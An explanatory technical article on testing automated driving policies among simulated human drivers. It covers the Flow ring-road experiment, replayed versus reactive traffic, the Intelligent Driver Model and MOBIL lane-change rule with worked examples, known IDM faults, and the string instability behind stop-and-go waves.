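# Testing automated driving in simulated traffic with human drivers: mixed speeds, stop-and-go waves and driver noise

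## What the test is and why one automated car is placed among simulated human drivers

Automated vehicles will share the road with human drivers for a long time, so the people who build or study them need to know how a given vehicle will behave in mixed traffic. A common way to find out is to put a single automated vehicle into simulated traffic, let models of human driving control all the other vehicles, and measure what happens.

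*Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) describes a small example that contains every part of the test. Twenty-two cars, each 5 m long, drive round a single-lane circular track 260 m in circumference, which leaves an average of about 6.8 m between bumpers. Twenty-one of them follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 that gives a driver's acceleration from the driver's own speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the car in front. The last car is under test. Its controller takes the car's speed, the gap ahead and the difference in speed from the car in front, and returns an acceleration. For the first five minutes the controller stays off and all 22 cars follow the formula. Small disturbances grow until cars on one part of the ring crawl or stop while the rest move freely. The controller then takes over its one car to test whether it can clear the jam. The best controllers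 in the paper do, and the whole ring settles close to 4.82 m/s, the speed at which all 22 cars could circulate steadily.

The car under test is the *automated vehicle*, and the other 21 are simulated *human-driven vehicles*. The automated vehicle's controller is called a *driving policy*. Di and Shi (2020), in *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy*, write a driving policy as a mapping φ: s → a from a state s (what the vehicle observes of the traffic) to an action a (such as an acceleration or a steering angle). The mapping can be a formula with a few parameters or a neural network with millions, and the test is the same for both. Traffic that contains both automated and human-driven vehicles is *mixed traffic*, and the automated share is the *penetration rate*, here 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. The simulation is *microscopic*, meaning that it tracks the position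 and speed of each vehicle and updates them every tenth of a second. Macroscopic models treat traffic as a fluid with a density and a mean speed. They scale better to whole cities, but they don't represent individual vehicles, so they can't be used to test a single car.

### Where the other vehicles come from

Instead of using a ring of formula-driven cars, developers can drive a sensor-equipped car through a city, record what every nearby vehicle does, and play that traffic back around the policy. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the nuPlan benchmark, which was built this way from 1,282 hours of manual driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. In *replay*, each surrounding vehicle repeats its recorded path at its recorded speed. *Rule-based drivers* start from recorded or invented positions and then follow a formula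 such as the IDM. *Learned drivers* are neural networks trained on recorded driving to predict a vehicle's next movement from its surroundings.

Replay reproduces real motion, but the recorded cars cannot react when the automated vehicle does something the recording car did not do. Suppose the recording car stayed in the right lane at 20 m/s while another driver came up in the left lane at 25 m/s. The policy under test decides to move left, 30 m ahead of that driver. On a road, the driver behind would ease off. Slowing at a gentle 1 m/s² would match the two speeds in five seconds and leave 17.5 m between the cars. In replay, the car behind stays at 25 m/s and hits the back of the automated vehicle six seconds after the lane change. The test records a crash that the other driver would easily have avoided. Replay can also make a policy look better than it is. If a recorded driver happened to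 brake at the right moment for an unrelated reason, the gap opens whatever the automated vehicle does.

How often this matters depends on how far the policy strays. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,636 scenes in which the automated vehicle turns, merges, changes lane or changes speed differently from the recording. Replayed traffic hit the automated vehicle in 83% of them. The rate is this high because the benchmark includes only scenes where the departure put pressure on another road user. Collisions are less common in ordinary driving. Baidu's *Apollo World* (2026) reports tests of the company's robotaxi software on a general set of recorded scenes, where 92.3% of runs finished without a collision under replay, compared with 98.9% when learned drivers replaced the recordings.

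Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, give the most useful breakdown because they separate collisions by fault. They ran four driving policies through reconstructed city scenes, and with replayed traffic 39 to 47% of episodes ended in a collision. Most of these collisions were not the policy's fault. In 195 of 656 episodes the automated vehicle was in a collision it did not cause, nearly always because a replayed car ran into its rear. The automated vehicle had braked hard before only 6% of the rear-end collisions, so hard braking does not explain most of them. When Li and colleagues let each replayed car brake by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) whenever something blocked its path, the number of episodes with a collision that was not the policy's fault fell from 195 to 9. Collisions that were the policy's fault rose from 113 to 139, a change too small to distinguish from chance,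 although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding that replay under-counts them. The ranking of the four policies stayed the same, so replay in this experiment greatly overstated the crash rate but got the order roughly right.

Some researchers still prefer to test among replayed vehicles. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes a policy that its developers trained among responsive vehicles but deliberately tested among replayed ones, because a responsive traffic model makes errors that affect the policy's score. This concern is fair, and it applies to every simulated driver in the field. A replayed car repeats what a real driver did even though the situation may have changed, while a modelled car responds to the current situation, but only as well as its model allows. Rule-based drivers in nuPlan, for instance, can only speed up or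 slow down along the centre line of their lane, so they never steer round an obstacle. Learned drivers can, but even the best of them in the ReactSim-Bench scenes caused about one collision with the automated vehicle in every seven scenes.

In a *closed-loop test*, the other vehicles respond to the automated vehicle. Karnchanachari and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any simulation in which the policy moves its own vehicle, even if the other traffic is replayed and does not respond. The ring test must be closed-loop in the stricter sense because it measures whether one car changes how 21 others move, and replayed cars move the same way whatever the automated car does.

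### Why only one automated vehicle

The first reason to test one automated car among simulated human drivers is that this resembles current traffic. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Even the larger fleet would be fewer than one in ten thousand of the vehicles registered in the country, so on most roads an automated vehicle meets human drivers and rarely another automated vehicle. Di and Shi divide the transition to automated driving into four phases, in which traffic is all human, mostly human, mostly automated and all automated. The test with one automated vehicle and many human-driven ones belongs to the mostly human phase.

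A ring road resembles real traffic less than it seems to. *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) lists the advantages of the layout: researchers can control the traffic density exactly, they can calibrate the driver model against real ring experiments, and a ring corresponds to an endless straight road on which the same traffic pattern repeats. On that endless road, though, one vehicle in 22 is automated, and all the automated vehicles run the same policy and do the same thing at the same moment. One automated car on the ring therefore represents a penetration rate of 4.5%, far above that of today's robotaxis.

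Using a single automated vehicle also makes it easier to tell what caused a change in traffic. If 21 drivers behave by the same rule before and after and only one car changes, then the change in traffic comes from that car. The physical experiment behind the simulated one used the same logic. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 or 22 real cars on a 260 m circle and automated the speed of one. They told the human drivers to "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead" whenever a gap opened. Drivers who hung back might have smoothed the traffic themselves, making it impossible to tell how much the automated car had contributed. However, the instruction makes the drivers less like ordinary commuters, some of whom do hang back.

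Finally, a single automated vehicle has no other automated vehicles to coordinate with. When Wu and colleagues put several automated vehicles on a 230 m ring under one shared policy, consecutive automated vehicles learned to drive closer together than the modelled humans do. This freed road space, and traffic on the ring moved faster than steady human traffic could, at 3.70 m/s with three automated vehicles and 4.44 m/s with eleven. These gains come from automated vehicles following one another, so they are weak evidence of how a policy deals with human drivers. The single vehicle also has to work with realistic information. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, point out that a real automated vehicle cannot see other drivers' intentions or plans and must infer them from how they move. A policy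 that controls one vehicle and observes only what that vehicle's sensors could supply has the same limitation.

Wu and colleagues distinguish three cases by the share of vehicles that are automated. In *isolated autonomy*, automated vehicles are so few that researchers can ignore their effect on the surrounding traffic, and they usually compare an automated vehicle with how well a human would have driven the same route. In *full autonomy*, every vehicle is automated, so human unpredictability disappears and the problem becomes one of coordination. *Mixed autonomy* is everything in between. Here Wu and colleagues score the traffic system as a whole, because human driving causes stop-and-go traffic and is therefore a poor standard for comparison. They also count adaptive cruise control, which already adjusts the speed of many privately owned cars to the vehicle ahead, as an early form of mixed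 autonomy.

A test with one automated vehicle can involve either isolated or mixed autonomy. A robotaxi in a simulated city is a case of isolated autonomy if the score covers only the robotaxi. If one of 22 cars on a ring is automated, the test is a case of mixed autonomy, because that car is enough to change the speed of all the others.

### Why simulate at all

Stern and colleagues' paper shows what testing with real cars involves. They needed 22 cars fitted with data loggers, a camera at the centre of the track, drivers with safety training, and a trained person at the wheel of the automated car throughout. An air horn started and stopped each run. They kept runs to between seven and ten minutes so that the drivers would not tire, and told everyone to steer out of the circle if a collision threatened. They took these measures on a flat, closed track with no lane changes or merging traffic.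 It would be irresponsible to repeat the experiment at motorway speed with an untried policy.

Simulation removes the danger and most of the cost. A policy that learns by trial and error drives badly for a long time at first, which is acceptable only when the crashes are not real. Wu and colleagues trained each learned policy on 6 million samples, or about 167 hours of driving at a tenth of a second per step, and the computation took six hours on three processors. They measured every policy at a range of traffic densities, with ten runs at each.

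Simulation also lets a researcher run the same traffic twice, which is impossible on a real road. The random parts of a run, such as the small errors in each modelled driver's acceleration, come from a random-number generator, and the number that starts the generator is its *seed*. Using the same seed, the researcher runs the traffic once with the policy controlling its car and once with that car driving like all the rest. The all-human run is the baseline, and a policy that does worse than the baseline is worse than leaving a person at the wheel. On a real track, the nearest equivalent is to compare the traffic before and after someone switches the automated vehicle on, but by then the same drivers have been driving for a few minutes longer.

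When Li and colleagues reran their full simulation with nothing changed, 5 to 6% of episodes switched between collision and no collision. Small differences grow in dense traffic, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence, and researchers average over many seeds.

### Two questions

People run these tests to answer two questions. The first is whether the automated vehicle can avoid collisions, make progress and give its passengers a tolerable ride in the traffic. The second is whether the vehicle improves the traffic. Di and Shi trace the split to two research communities. Robotics researchers want the best driving policy for one car in an unpredictable environment, while transportation researchers study congestion, delay, emissions and safety across all the vehicles.

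The closed-loop score in nuPlan covers at-fault collisions, keeping to the drivable area, driving in the right direction, time to collision, progress along the route, the speed limit and comfort. These all describe the automated vehicle, so a policy could leave a queue of braking cars behind it without lowering its score. The ring score of Wu and colleagues instead rewards the average speed of all 22 vehicles and penalises acceleration.

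Showing that an automated car avoids collisions does not show that it improves traffic, or vice versa. A very cautious policy might never hit anything and still slow everyone behind it. Success on the ring is no evidence that a car can handle a driver cutting in, because the ring has only one lane. Wu and colleagues noticed this limitation in their own results. The simplest of their learned policies brought the ring close to the ideal speed, but it left the largest gaps in front of its car. With a second lane, other drivers would have been tempted to move into those gaps.

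## How a simulated human driver chooses speed and lane

On the single-lane ring, a simulated human driver decides only how hard to accelerate or brake. On a road with several lanes, the driver also decides whether to change lanes. Simulators usually handle these decisions separately. A car-following model gives the acceleration, and a lane-change rule compares the accelerations the driver would have in each lane.

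### Speed

The IDM comes from *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* by Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), three physicists who wanted to reproduce the jams that detectors had recorded on German motorways. It gives a driver's acceleration as

dv/dt = a [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)² ]

where v is the driver's own speed, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and s\* is the gap the driver wants at that moment:

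s\* = s₀ + max( 0, vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)) )

Δv is the driver's own speed minus the speed of the vehicle ahead. The other symbols are constants that describe the driver.

| Constant | Symbol | Common value in tests | Value in the 2000 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed | v₀ | 30 m/s | 33.3 m/s |
| Time gap | T | 1.0 s | 1.6 s |
| Maximum acceleration | a | 1.0 m/s² | 0.73 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking | b | 1.5 m/s² | 1.67 m/s² |
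| Minimum gap | s₀ | 2 m | 2 m |
| Acceleration exponent | δ | 4 | 4 |

The term 1 − (v/v₀)^δ describes driving on an empty road. A stationary car starts with the maximum acceleration a, and its acceleration falls to zero as it reaches the desired speed v₀. With δ = 4, most of this fall happens at higher speeds. The driver still accelerates at 94% of the maximum at half the desired speed, and at 34% at nine-tenths of it.

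The term (s\*/s)² describes braking. When the actual gap s equals the desired gap s\*, this term is 1 and cancels the maximum acceleration. When the gap is smaller, the driver brakes, and the braking grows quickly as the gap shrinks because the term is squared.

The desired gap has a fixed part s₀, which the driver keeps even in a stationary queue, a part vT that grows with speed, and a part that depends on how fast the driver is closing in. The last part produces sensible braking. For example, a simulator represents a red light as a stationary vehicle of zero length, so Δv = v. If we ignore the other terms, the driver brakes at (v²/2s)²/b, where v²/2s is the constant deceleration that would stop the car exactly at the light and b is the comfortable deceleration, here 1.5 m/s². A driver doing 15 m/s when the light turns red 60 m ahead needs 1.9 m/s² but brakes at 2.3, so the required deceleration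 then falls. From 100 m, the driver needs 1.1 m/s² but brakes at only 0.8, so the required deceleration rises. In both cases it moves towards 1.5, and Treiber and Kesting show in *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies* that this holds in general.

For example, a driver with the common values is doing 10 m/s, 15 m behind a car doing 8 m/s. The desired gap is 2 + 10 × 1 + (10 × 2)/(2√1.5) = 20.2 m, about 5 m more than the actual gap. The acceleration is 1 − (10/30)⁴ − (20.2/15)² = 1 − 0.01 − 1.81 = −0.82 m/s², so the driver brakes gently. If the car ahead were also doing 10 m/s, the desired gap would be 12 m and the driver would speed up at 0.35 m/s².

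Papers differ on the sign of the relative speed. Treiber and his co-authors make it positive when the driver is catching up, but some others subtract the driver's speed from the leader's, and then the term needs a minus sign in front. The two conventions are easy to mix up. With the wrong sign in the example (Δv = −2), the desired gap shrinks to 3.8 m and the driver accelerates at 0.92 m/s² towards the slower car. *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* (Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues, 2021) uses the driver's speed minus the leader's in its main definition, but one of its later variants uses the leader's minus the driver's and still has the plus sign in front.

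If every car holds a steady speed, the acceleration and Δv are both zero, and solving for the gap gives

s = (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)^δ)

For the average gap on the 22-car ring, this gives the steady speed of 4.82 m/s that the best controllers approached.

The common test values are the ones Treiber and Kesting give for motorway traffic, except that the desired speed is slightly lower. The driver in Treiber and colleagues' 2000 paper leaves more room and takes 45 seconds to reach 100 km/h. Few cars are that slow, but they thought the value about right for everyday driving. Some authors choose constants to produce a particular kind of traffic. *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, the guide to an online traffic simulation, sets the maximum acceleration at 0.3 m/s² to encourage stop-and-go waves, while giving 0.8 to 2.5 m/s² as the realistic range. Results from two IDM simulations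 are therefore hard to compare without checking the constants.

With any of these constants, the simulated driver knows the gap and the closing speed exactly and reacts with no delay. Treiber and Kesting write that the model is closer to adaptive cruise control than to a person. It is also deterministic, which *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025) counts among its main limitations. Two drivers with the same constants do the same thing in the same situation, so many tests vary the constants from driver to driver and add noise.

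### From accelerations to positions

The formula gives the acceleration at one instant, and the simulator has to turn it into movement. At each time step it works out every driver's acceleration from the current speeds and gaps, treats that acceleration as constant for the length of the step Δt, and then updates every car:

new speed = v + (dv/dt) Δt

new position = x + vΔt + ½ (dv/dt) Δt²

new gap = leader's new position − own new position − leader's length

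Positions refer to the front bumper. In the worked example, with a step of 0.1 s, the driver slows to 9.918 m/s and moves forward 0.996 m. If the leader holds 8 m/s, it moves 0.8 m, so the gap shrinks to 14.80 m. The next acceleration is −0.78 m/s², which is slightly gentler braking than in the previous step, and the calculation repeats.

This is the *ballistic* update. SUMO, the open-source traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center, also offers an Euler update, which moves each car at its new speed for the whole step. In the example, the resulting positions differ by 4 mm. According to the online guide, all steps shorter than half a second give essentially the same IDM traffic.

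The simulator needs an extra rule for a car that is about to stop. A car travelling at 0.1 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² would be moving backwards at 0.1 m/s after a time step of 0.1 s. The simulator instead sets its speed to zero and moves it forward only its stopping distance, here 2.5 mm.

### Lane

A widely used rule for changing lanes is MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes". It uses accelerations to measure both the benefit and the danger of a lane change. The accelerations come from whatever car-following model the simulator already uses, so MOBIL needs few constants of its own.

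The rule involves the driver who may change lane (c), the driver who would then be behind in the new lane (n), and the driver behind in the old lane (o). For each of them the simulator calculates the acceleration a without the change and the acceleration ã as if the change had already happened. The safety criterion is

ã_n > −b_safe

with b_safe typically 4 m/s², so nobody may move in front of a driver who would then have to brake harder than that. The incentive criterion is

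(ã_c − a_c) + p [ (ã_n − a_n) + (ã_o − a_o) ] > Δa_th

The first bracket is what the driver changing lane gains, and the second is what the two neighbours gain or lose, weighted by the *politeness factor* p. The threshold Δa_th, typically 0.2 m/s², stops drivers from changing lane for a negligible advantage. The politeness factor typically ranges from 0 to 0.5. At p = 0 drivers consider only themselves. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) describes negative values as aggressive, since these drivers count a neighbour's loss as a benefit. For countries where drivers must keep right, the rule has an extra constant that makes it easier to move right than left.

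Suppose the driver from the worked example, who is travelling at 10 m/s and is 15 m behind a car doing 8 m/s, now has a second lane available. In that lane, one car is 30 m ahead of the driver and another is 12 m behind, both doing 12 m/s. In the current lane, another car follows 15 m behind the driver at 10 m/s. All cars are 5 m long and use the IDM with the common parameter values.

By changing lane, the driver would go from −0.82 to +0.97 m/s², a gain of 1.79. The new follower would go from accelerating at 0.89 to braking at 2.96, a loss of 3.84. The old follower would gain 0.31, because the slow car ahead is further away than the car that left. The new follower's braking is within the 4 m/s² limit, so the change is safe. A driver with p = 0 compares 1.79 with the threshold of 0.2 and changes lane. A driver with p = 0.5 subtracts half of the neighbours' net loss, which leaves 0.02, below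 the threshold, and stays in lane. If the new follower were 10 m behind instead of 12 m, it would have to brake at 4.7 m/s², and the safety criterion would prevent the change even for a driver with p = 0.

There is little evidence for the values of these constants. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) keeps the standard MOBIL values because lane changes were too rare in its German motorway recordings for a reliable fit. *Predicting highway lane-changing maneuvers* (2022) fits the MOBIL and IDM constants together, with separate fits for overtaking and for moving back to the slower lane afterwards. For moving back, the best-fitting time gap was four times as long as for overtaking, and the comfortable braking was half as strong. Drivers' preferences presumably do not change this much between the two manoeuvres, so the fit suggests that the rule misses something about how they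 decide.

By default, SUMO uses its own lane-changing model rather than MOBIL. Erdmann's *Lane-Changing Model in SUMO* introduced this model, which ranks a driver's motives in four layers. A driver may change lane to reach a turning, to make room for someone else, to go faster, or to obey a keep-right rule, and the user can set how eager drivers are for each.

### Other models of the driver

Gipps's model of 1981 starts from a safe speed instead of a desired gap. This is the highest speed from which a driver, after a reaction time Δt, could still stop behind a leader who brakes to a standstill. In the simplified form that Treiber and Kesting use, both cars brake at the same rate b, and the speed in the next step is

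v_new = min[ v + aΔt, v₀, v_safe ], with v_safe = −bΔt + √( b²Δt² + v_lead² + 2b(s − s₀) )

With the constants from the worked example and a reaction time of one second, the safe speed is 8.76 m/s. The driver slows by 1.24 m/s over the next second, braking harder than the IDM driver, who starts at 0.82 m/s². The simplified model is easy to understand and robust, but in ordinary following its drivers only accelerate at a, brake at b or hold their speed, which Treiber and Kesting call "robotic".

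Krauss's model of the late 1990s is essentially a Gipps model with a random element. Each driver calculates a safe speed, then drives slower by a small random amount to represent imperfect driving. According to SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes*, a modified version of this model is SUMO's default, so a researcher who tests a driving policy in SUMO traffic without choosing a car-following model gets Krauss drivers, not IDM ones. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, describe how the default differs from the published formula. Krauss replaced the square root in the safe-speed formula with an approximation because square roots were slow to compute on the machines of the time. SUMO's developers later rewrote the calculation to suit each of SUMO's two position-update methods, partly because the original formula could produce collisions.

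In the optimal velocity model, which physicists favoured because they could analyse it by hand, a driver has an ideal speed V(s) for each gap s and adjusts towards it with a fixed time constant τ: dv/dt = (V(s) − v)/τ. The model ignores the speed of the car ahead, so a driver 15 m behind it accelerates the same whether it is doing 8 m/s or parked. Treiber and colleagues found that with typical constants the cars avoid crashes only if τ is below 0.9 s, while realistic values are 10 to 40 s. With a desired speed of 30 m/s, a τ of 0.9 s produces accelerations of up to 33 m/s², over three times gravity.

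The Nagel–Schreckenberg model of 1992 is cruder still and much faster to compute. It divides the road into cells of 7.5 m, each empty or holding one car, and gives each car a whole-number speed from 0 to 5 cells per second. Every second, each driver speeds up by one if below the limit, slows down if there are too few empty cells ahead, slows by one more with a fixed probability, and moves. The model is useful for studying large networks because it is fast and jams form in it. It is a poor setting for testing a driving policy because the smallest change of speed is 7.5 m/s in one second.

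### Where the IDM goes wrong

Treiber and Kesting list three practical faults in their own model. One is that it brakes too hard when a driver is above the desired speed. If a driver doing 30 m/s enters a zone where the desired speed drops to 15 m/s, the formula gives 1 − 2⁴ = −15 m/s² on an empty road, far beyond what tyres can deliver. Another is that the steady gap is much too long near the desired speed. At 27 m/s the constants imply a gap of 29 m, but the formula settles at 49 m. Their Improved IDM fixes these two faults with no new constants, and in the speed-limit example it brakes at about 1.3 m/s².

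The third fault, overreacting when a car cuts in, matters most for testing an automated vehicle. If two cars are doing 120 km/h and one moves into the other's lane, leaving a gap of 10 m where the driver behind wants 35 m, the IDM brakes at 12.5 m/s². A person would ease off and let the gap reopen, trusting that the car ahead is not about to make an emergency stop. The IDM does not include that assumption. Treiber and Kesting address this with a further version that also uses the leader's acceleration and, in this situation, brakes at roughly the comfortable rate. With plain IDM drivers behind it, a policy that changes lane sharply will look more disruptive than it would among people. MOBIL will also reject gaps that a person would take, because its safety check uses the braking calculated by the IDM. The SUMO documentation warns that, with default constants, IDM drivers are also very conservative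 about the gaps they accept under SUMO's own lane-change model.

Albeaik and colleagues found a different, mathematical fault in the IDM. When a car is stationary and its gap s is smaller than the minimum gap s₀, the speed terms vanish and the acceleration is a(1 − (s₀/s)²), which is negative, so the car starts to reverse. With a gap of 1.5 m, the acceleration is −0.78 m/s². Treiber and Kesting require any complete car-following model to produce "no backwards movement" in this situation and present the IDM as meeting this requirement, but the formula alone does not. The max in the desired gap does not prevent the reversal because it has no effect at zero speed.

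Such a car can appear even in a well set-up simulation. Albeaik and colleagues expect it wherever vehicles change lane or join from a slip road. MOBIL also allows it. With the common parameter values, a driver may move in front of a stationary car if the gap left is at least 0.9 m, because the predicted braking is then still within 4 m/s².

Once a car reverses faster than its desired speed, the free-road part of the formula also pushes it backwards, because the term (v/v₀)⁴ is positive whichever way the car is moving. Albeaik and colleagues prove that the speed can then fall to minus infinity in a finite time, after which the equations have no solution. In one of their simulations, with a desired speed of 1 m/s, this takes about 1.06 seconds. They describe the range of constants that allow this as rather general, but their proof needs a desired speed below roughly s₀/T, which is 2 m/s with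 the common values. The proof therefore doesn't show that speeds become infinite in ordinary IDM traffic, though reversing cars are still a practical problem there.

The most obvious of the several repairs compared is to treat every negative speed as zero when moving the car and calculating its acceleration. The car then stays put, but the hidden speed variable keeps falling below zero and has to rise back before the car can move. In one run, the leader was about 8.5 m away by the time both cars were moving. Limiting the braking as well guarantees that the model's equations have a solution for all time, but it lets a car that is going too fast drive through the one ahead.

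Two other repairs work better. The first multiplies the braking term by a factor that falls to zero as the car comes to a stop. The car never reverses, but it never quite stops, and the proof assumes that the leader always keeps moving, which it may not do in stop-and-go traffic. The second sets the acceleration to zero whenever the car is stationary and the gap is below s₀, and it needs no new constants. Albeaik and colleagues prove that the model with this change has exactly one solution over any period, even if the leader sometimes stops, and that it keeps the original model's lower bound on the gap. In their simulations, the two repairs gave almost the same average gaps.

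The last repair is close to the stopping rule that simulators already apply. Albeaik and colleagues object to programmers adding such rules afterwards, because the simulated traffic may then not be a solution of any stated model. They include the rule in the model itself. A simulation that uses the formula without the rule will still show cars reversing in a queue whenever another car squeezes in.

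## How stop-and-go waves form

Drivers following one another round a ring can come to a halt with nothing in their way, in real cars as well as in simulations. In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues published an experiment in which 22 cars drove round a flat, single-lane circle 230 m in circumference. The circle had no junctions, hills or traffic lights, and the researchers asked every driver to hold about 30 km/h. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, but small differences in speed grew into a jam. According to *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, a report in the mathematics magazine Plus, some cars almost stopped while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front. The jam travelled backwards at about 20 km/h, as jams do on Japanese motorways, because cars kept leaving at its front while others joined at its back.

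Physicists had argued since the 1990s that smooth traffic becomes unstable above a critical density of cars. The Institute of Physics suggested in its news release *An accident?* (2008) that road builders might use this density to decide how many cars a road should carry. But an experiment with a fixed number of cars cannot locate the critical density.

Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, including Sugiyama, varied the number of cars on a 314 m circle in the Nagoya Dome and reported the results in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (2013). Over two days in December 2009, 52 students took turns driving, with between 10 and 40 identical small cars on the circle at a time and a target speed of 30 km/h. A laser scanner at the centre tracked every car. On the second day, 25 cars ran smoothly. With 30 cars, a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped cars formed and moved backwards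 around the circle at about 20 km/h. With 34, clusters of slow cars appeared and dissolved. Tadaki and colleagues put the critical density between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre. The 2008 experiment was above this range, at 0.096, and the simulated ring of 22 cars on 260 m is inside it, at 0.085.

The critical density on a Japanese expressway is about 0.025 cars per metre, much lower than in the stadium. Tadaki and colleagues consider the two figures consistent, because free-flowing cars on the expressway travel three times as fast and need about three times the spacing.

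Near the threshold, the same number of cars can jam or flow smoothly. One run with 30 cars produced a persistent jam, while another went from jammed to smooth and back towards a jam. Physicists call smooth flow *metastable* when it survives small disturbances but not large ones. The threshold also depends on how people drive. On the first day, the drivers were so cautious that the variation in speed did not grow with density, even with 40 cars on the circle. Tadaki and colleagues kept only the warm-up runs from that day, so their critical density applies to students who were willing to keep up with the car in front.

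### String instability

A line of IDM drivers with a time gap of one second is moving steadily when the front car slows by 1 m/s and holds its new speed. The driver behind now wants a gap 1 m shorter, but cannot slow down instantly, so the gap shrinks until the two speeds match. If it has shrunk by exactly 1 m by then, the adjustment is over. If it has shrunk by more, the second driver has to go slower than the first for a while to reopen it. The second car's speed then dips further than the first's, the third's dips further still, and a car far enough back stops.

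When the leader speeds up, the reverse happens. The follower drops too far behind and has to drive faster than the leader to catch up, as the drivers who reached 40 km/h did.

Giammarino, Baldi and colleagues (2021), in *Traffic Flow on a Ring with a Single Autonomous Vehicle*, call traffic string stable if a disturbance to one vehicle does not grow as it passes along the line. Otherwise the traffic is string unstable. Whether a car-following model is string stable depends on how strongly its drivers react to three things, each measured by a slope of the acceleration formula at the steady speed:

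- f_s is the change in acceleration for each extra metre of gap.
- f_l is the change for each extra 1 m/s of the leader's speed.
- f_v is the change for each extra 1 m/s of the driver's own speed, and is negative.

If the leader's speed swings gently up and down at a frequency ω (in radians per second), the follower's speed swings at the same frequency. The ratio G of the follower's swing to the leader's satisfies

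G² = (f_s² + f_l²ω²) / ((f_s − ω²)² + f_v²ω²)

The swing grows from car to car if G is above 1, which happens when ω² < 2f_s + f_l² − f_v². If the right-hand side is zero or negative, no frequency satisfies this and every swing dies away. The traffic is therefore string stable when f_v² − f_l² ≥ 2f_s. *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (Korbmacher, Khound and colleagues, 2025) gives this condition for car-following models in general.

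A rearranged version is easier to interpret. Let v_e(s) be the steady speed that goes with a gap s, and let v_e′ be its slope, the extra speed a driver settles at for each extra metre of gap. This slope equals f_s / (−f_v − f_l), so dividing both sides of the condition by −f_v − f_l gives

2v_e′ ≤ f_l − f_v

The left side is large when drivers keep short time gaps, because a small change in the gap then calls for a large change in speed. The right side measures how strongly drivers respond to their own speed and the leader's. Traffic is unstable when the left side is larger than the right. Papers write this condition in several ways. *Stability of heterogeneous linear and nonlinear car-following models* (2024), for instance, uses the speed difference in place of the leader's speed, which changes the symbols but not the result.

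### The criterion on the 22-car ring

With the common IDM values, the simulated 22-car ring has an average gap of 6.82 m and a steady speed of 4.82 m/s. The free-road part of the formula hardly matters at this speed, so the three slopes are approximately

f_s = 2a/s = 2/6.82 = 0.29 per s²

f_l = (a/s) × v/√(ab) = 0.58 per s

f_v = −(2a/s) × (T + v/(2√(ab))) = −0.87 per s

The slope of the steady speed is 0.29/(0.87 − 0.58), or about 1.0 per second, so the left side of the criterion is about 2.0. The right side is 0.58 + 0.87 = 1.45. The condition fails, so uniform flow is string unstable.

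Speed swings with a period longer than about 16 seconds grow as they pass back through these drivers, and those with shorter periods shrink. The swings grow fastest at a period of about 25 seconds, where each car's swing is 3% larger than that of the car ahead. A driver would not notice a 3% difference, but over 21 followers it almost doubles the swing.

The minimum gap s₀ has a large effect here. Korbmacher and colleagues also derive a stability condition for a version of the IDM without a minimum gap, (v/a)(1 − √(a/b)) ≤ T. With the common values and a speed of 4.82 m/s, the left side is 0.88 s and the right side is 1 s, so this condition would wrongly classify the ring as stable.

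*Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* identifies the maximum acceleration a as the main control on the stability of IDM traffic, and suggests that values above 1.5 m/s² give stable traffic in nearly all plausible cases. The common test values, a minimum gap of 2 m and a time gap of 1 s, are an exception, because the condition at crawling speeds becomes a ≥ s₀/T², which is 2 m/s² for these values. *Theoretical vs. Empirical Classification and Prediction of Congested Traffic States* (2009) adds that when a is below s₀/T², the instability extends up to the density of a standing queue. On the 260 m ring, the criterion requires a maximum acceleration of about 1.7 m/s² if nothing else changes. Alternatively, drivers could keep a time gap of about 1.7 s, but the steady speed would then fall to 2.8 m/s. The cautious students on the first day in Nagoya may have done something similar.

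The criterion is exact only for an endless line of cars, where waves can be any length. When traffic is only just unstable, the waves that grow are extremely long. On a ring, a whole number of waves must fit, so the longest possible wave on the 22-car ring is 22 cars long. Korbmacher and colleagues note that meeting the criterion is sufficient for stability on a finite ring, but a ring that fails it may also be stable.

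The 22-car ring therefore needs its own calculation, which gives a growth rate for each possible wave. With the common IDM values, a single wave round the whole ring grows by about 2% per second and doubles in about 34 seconds. Two waves at once, each 11 cars long, slowly die away, and so do three. Uniform flow on the ring is therefore unstable, as the criterion suggests, but only because of the single wave. A ring of 11 cars on 130 m would have the same gap, and the criterion would still indicate instability, but the traffic would be stable. Giammarino and colleagues found the same effect with a different model of human driving. In their calculations, rings of 3 cars were stable over a much wider range of driver constants than rings of 500. They also derive an exact stability condition for any number of cars.

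At a growth rate of 2% per second, a disturbance of 1 cm/s would reach about 4 m/s in five minutes, which is almost the full speed of the cars. The calculation holds only for small disturbances, so it cannot describe the jam, but it explains why Wu and colleagues could leave their controller off for five minutes and expect a wave. It also shows that a wave, while still small, moves backwards round the ring at about 5 m/s (18 km/h), close to the 20 km/h that both Japanese experiments measured.

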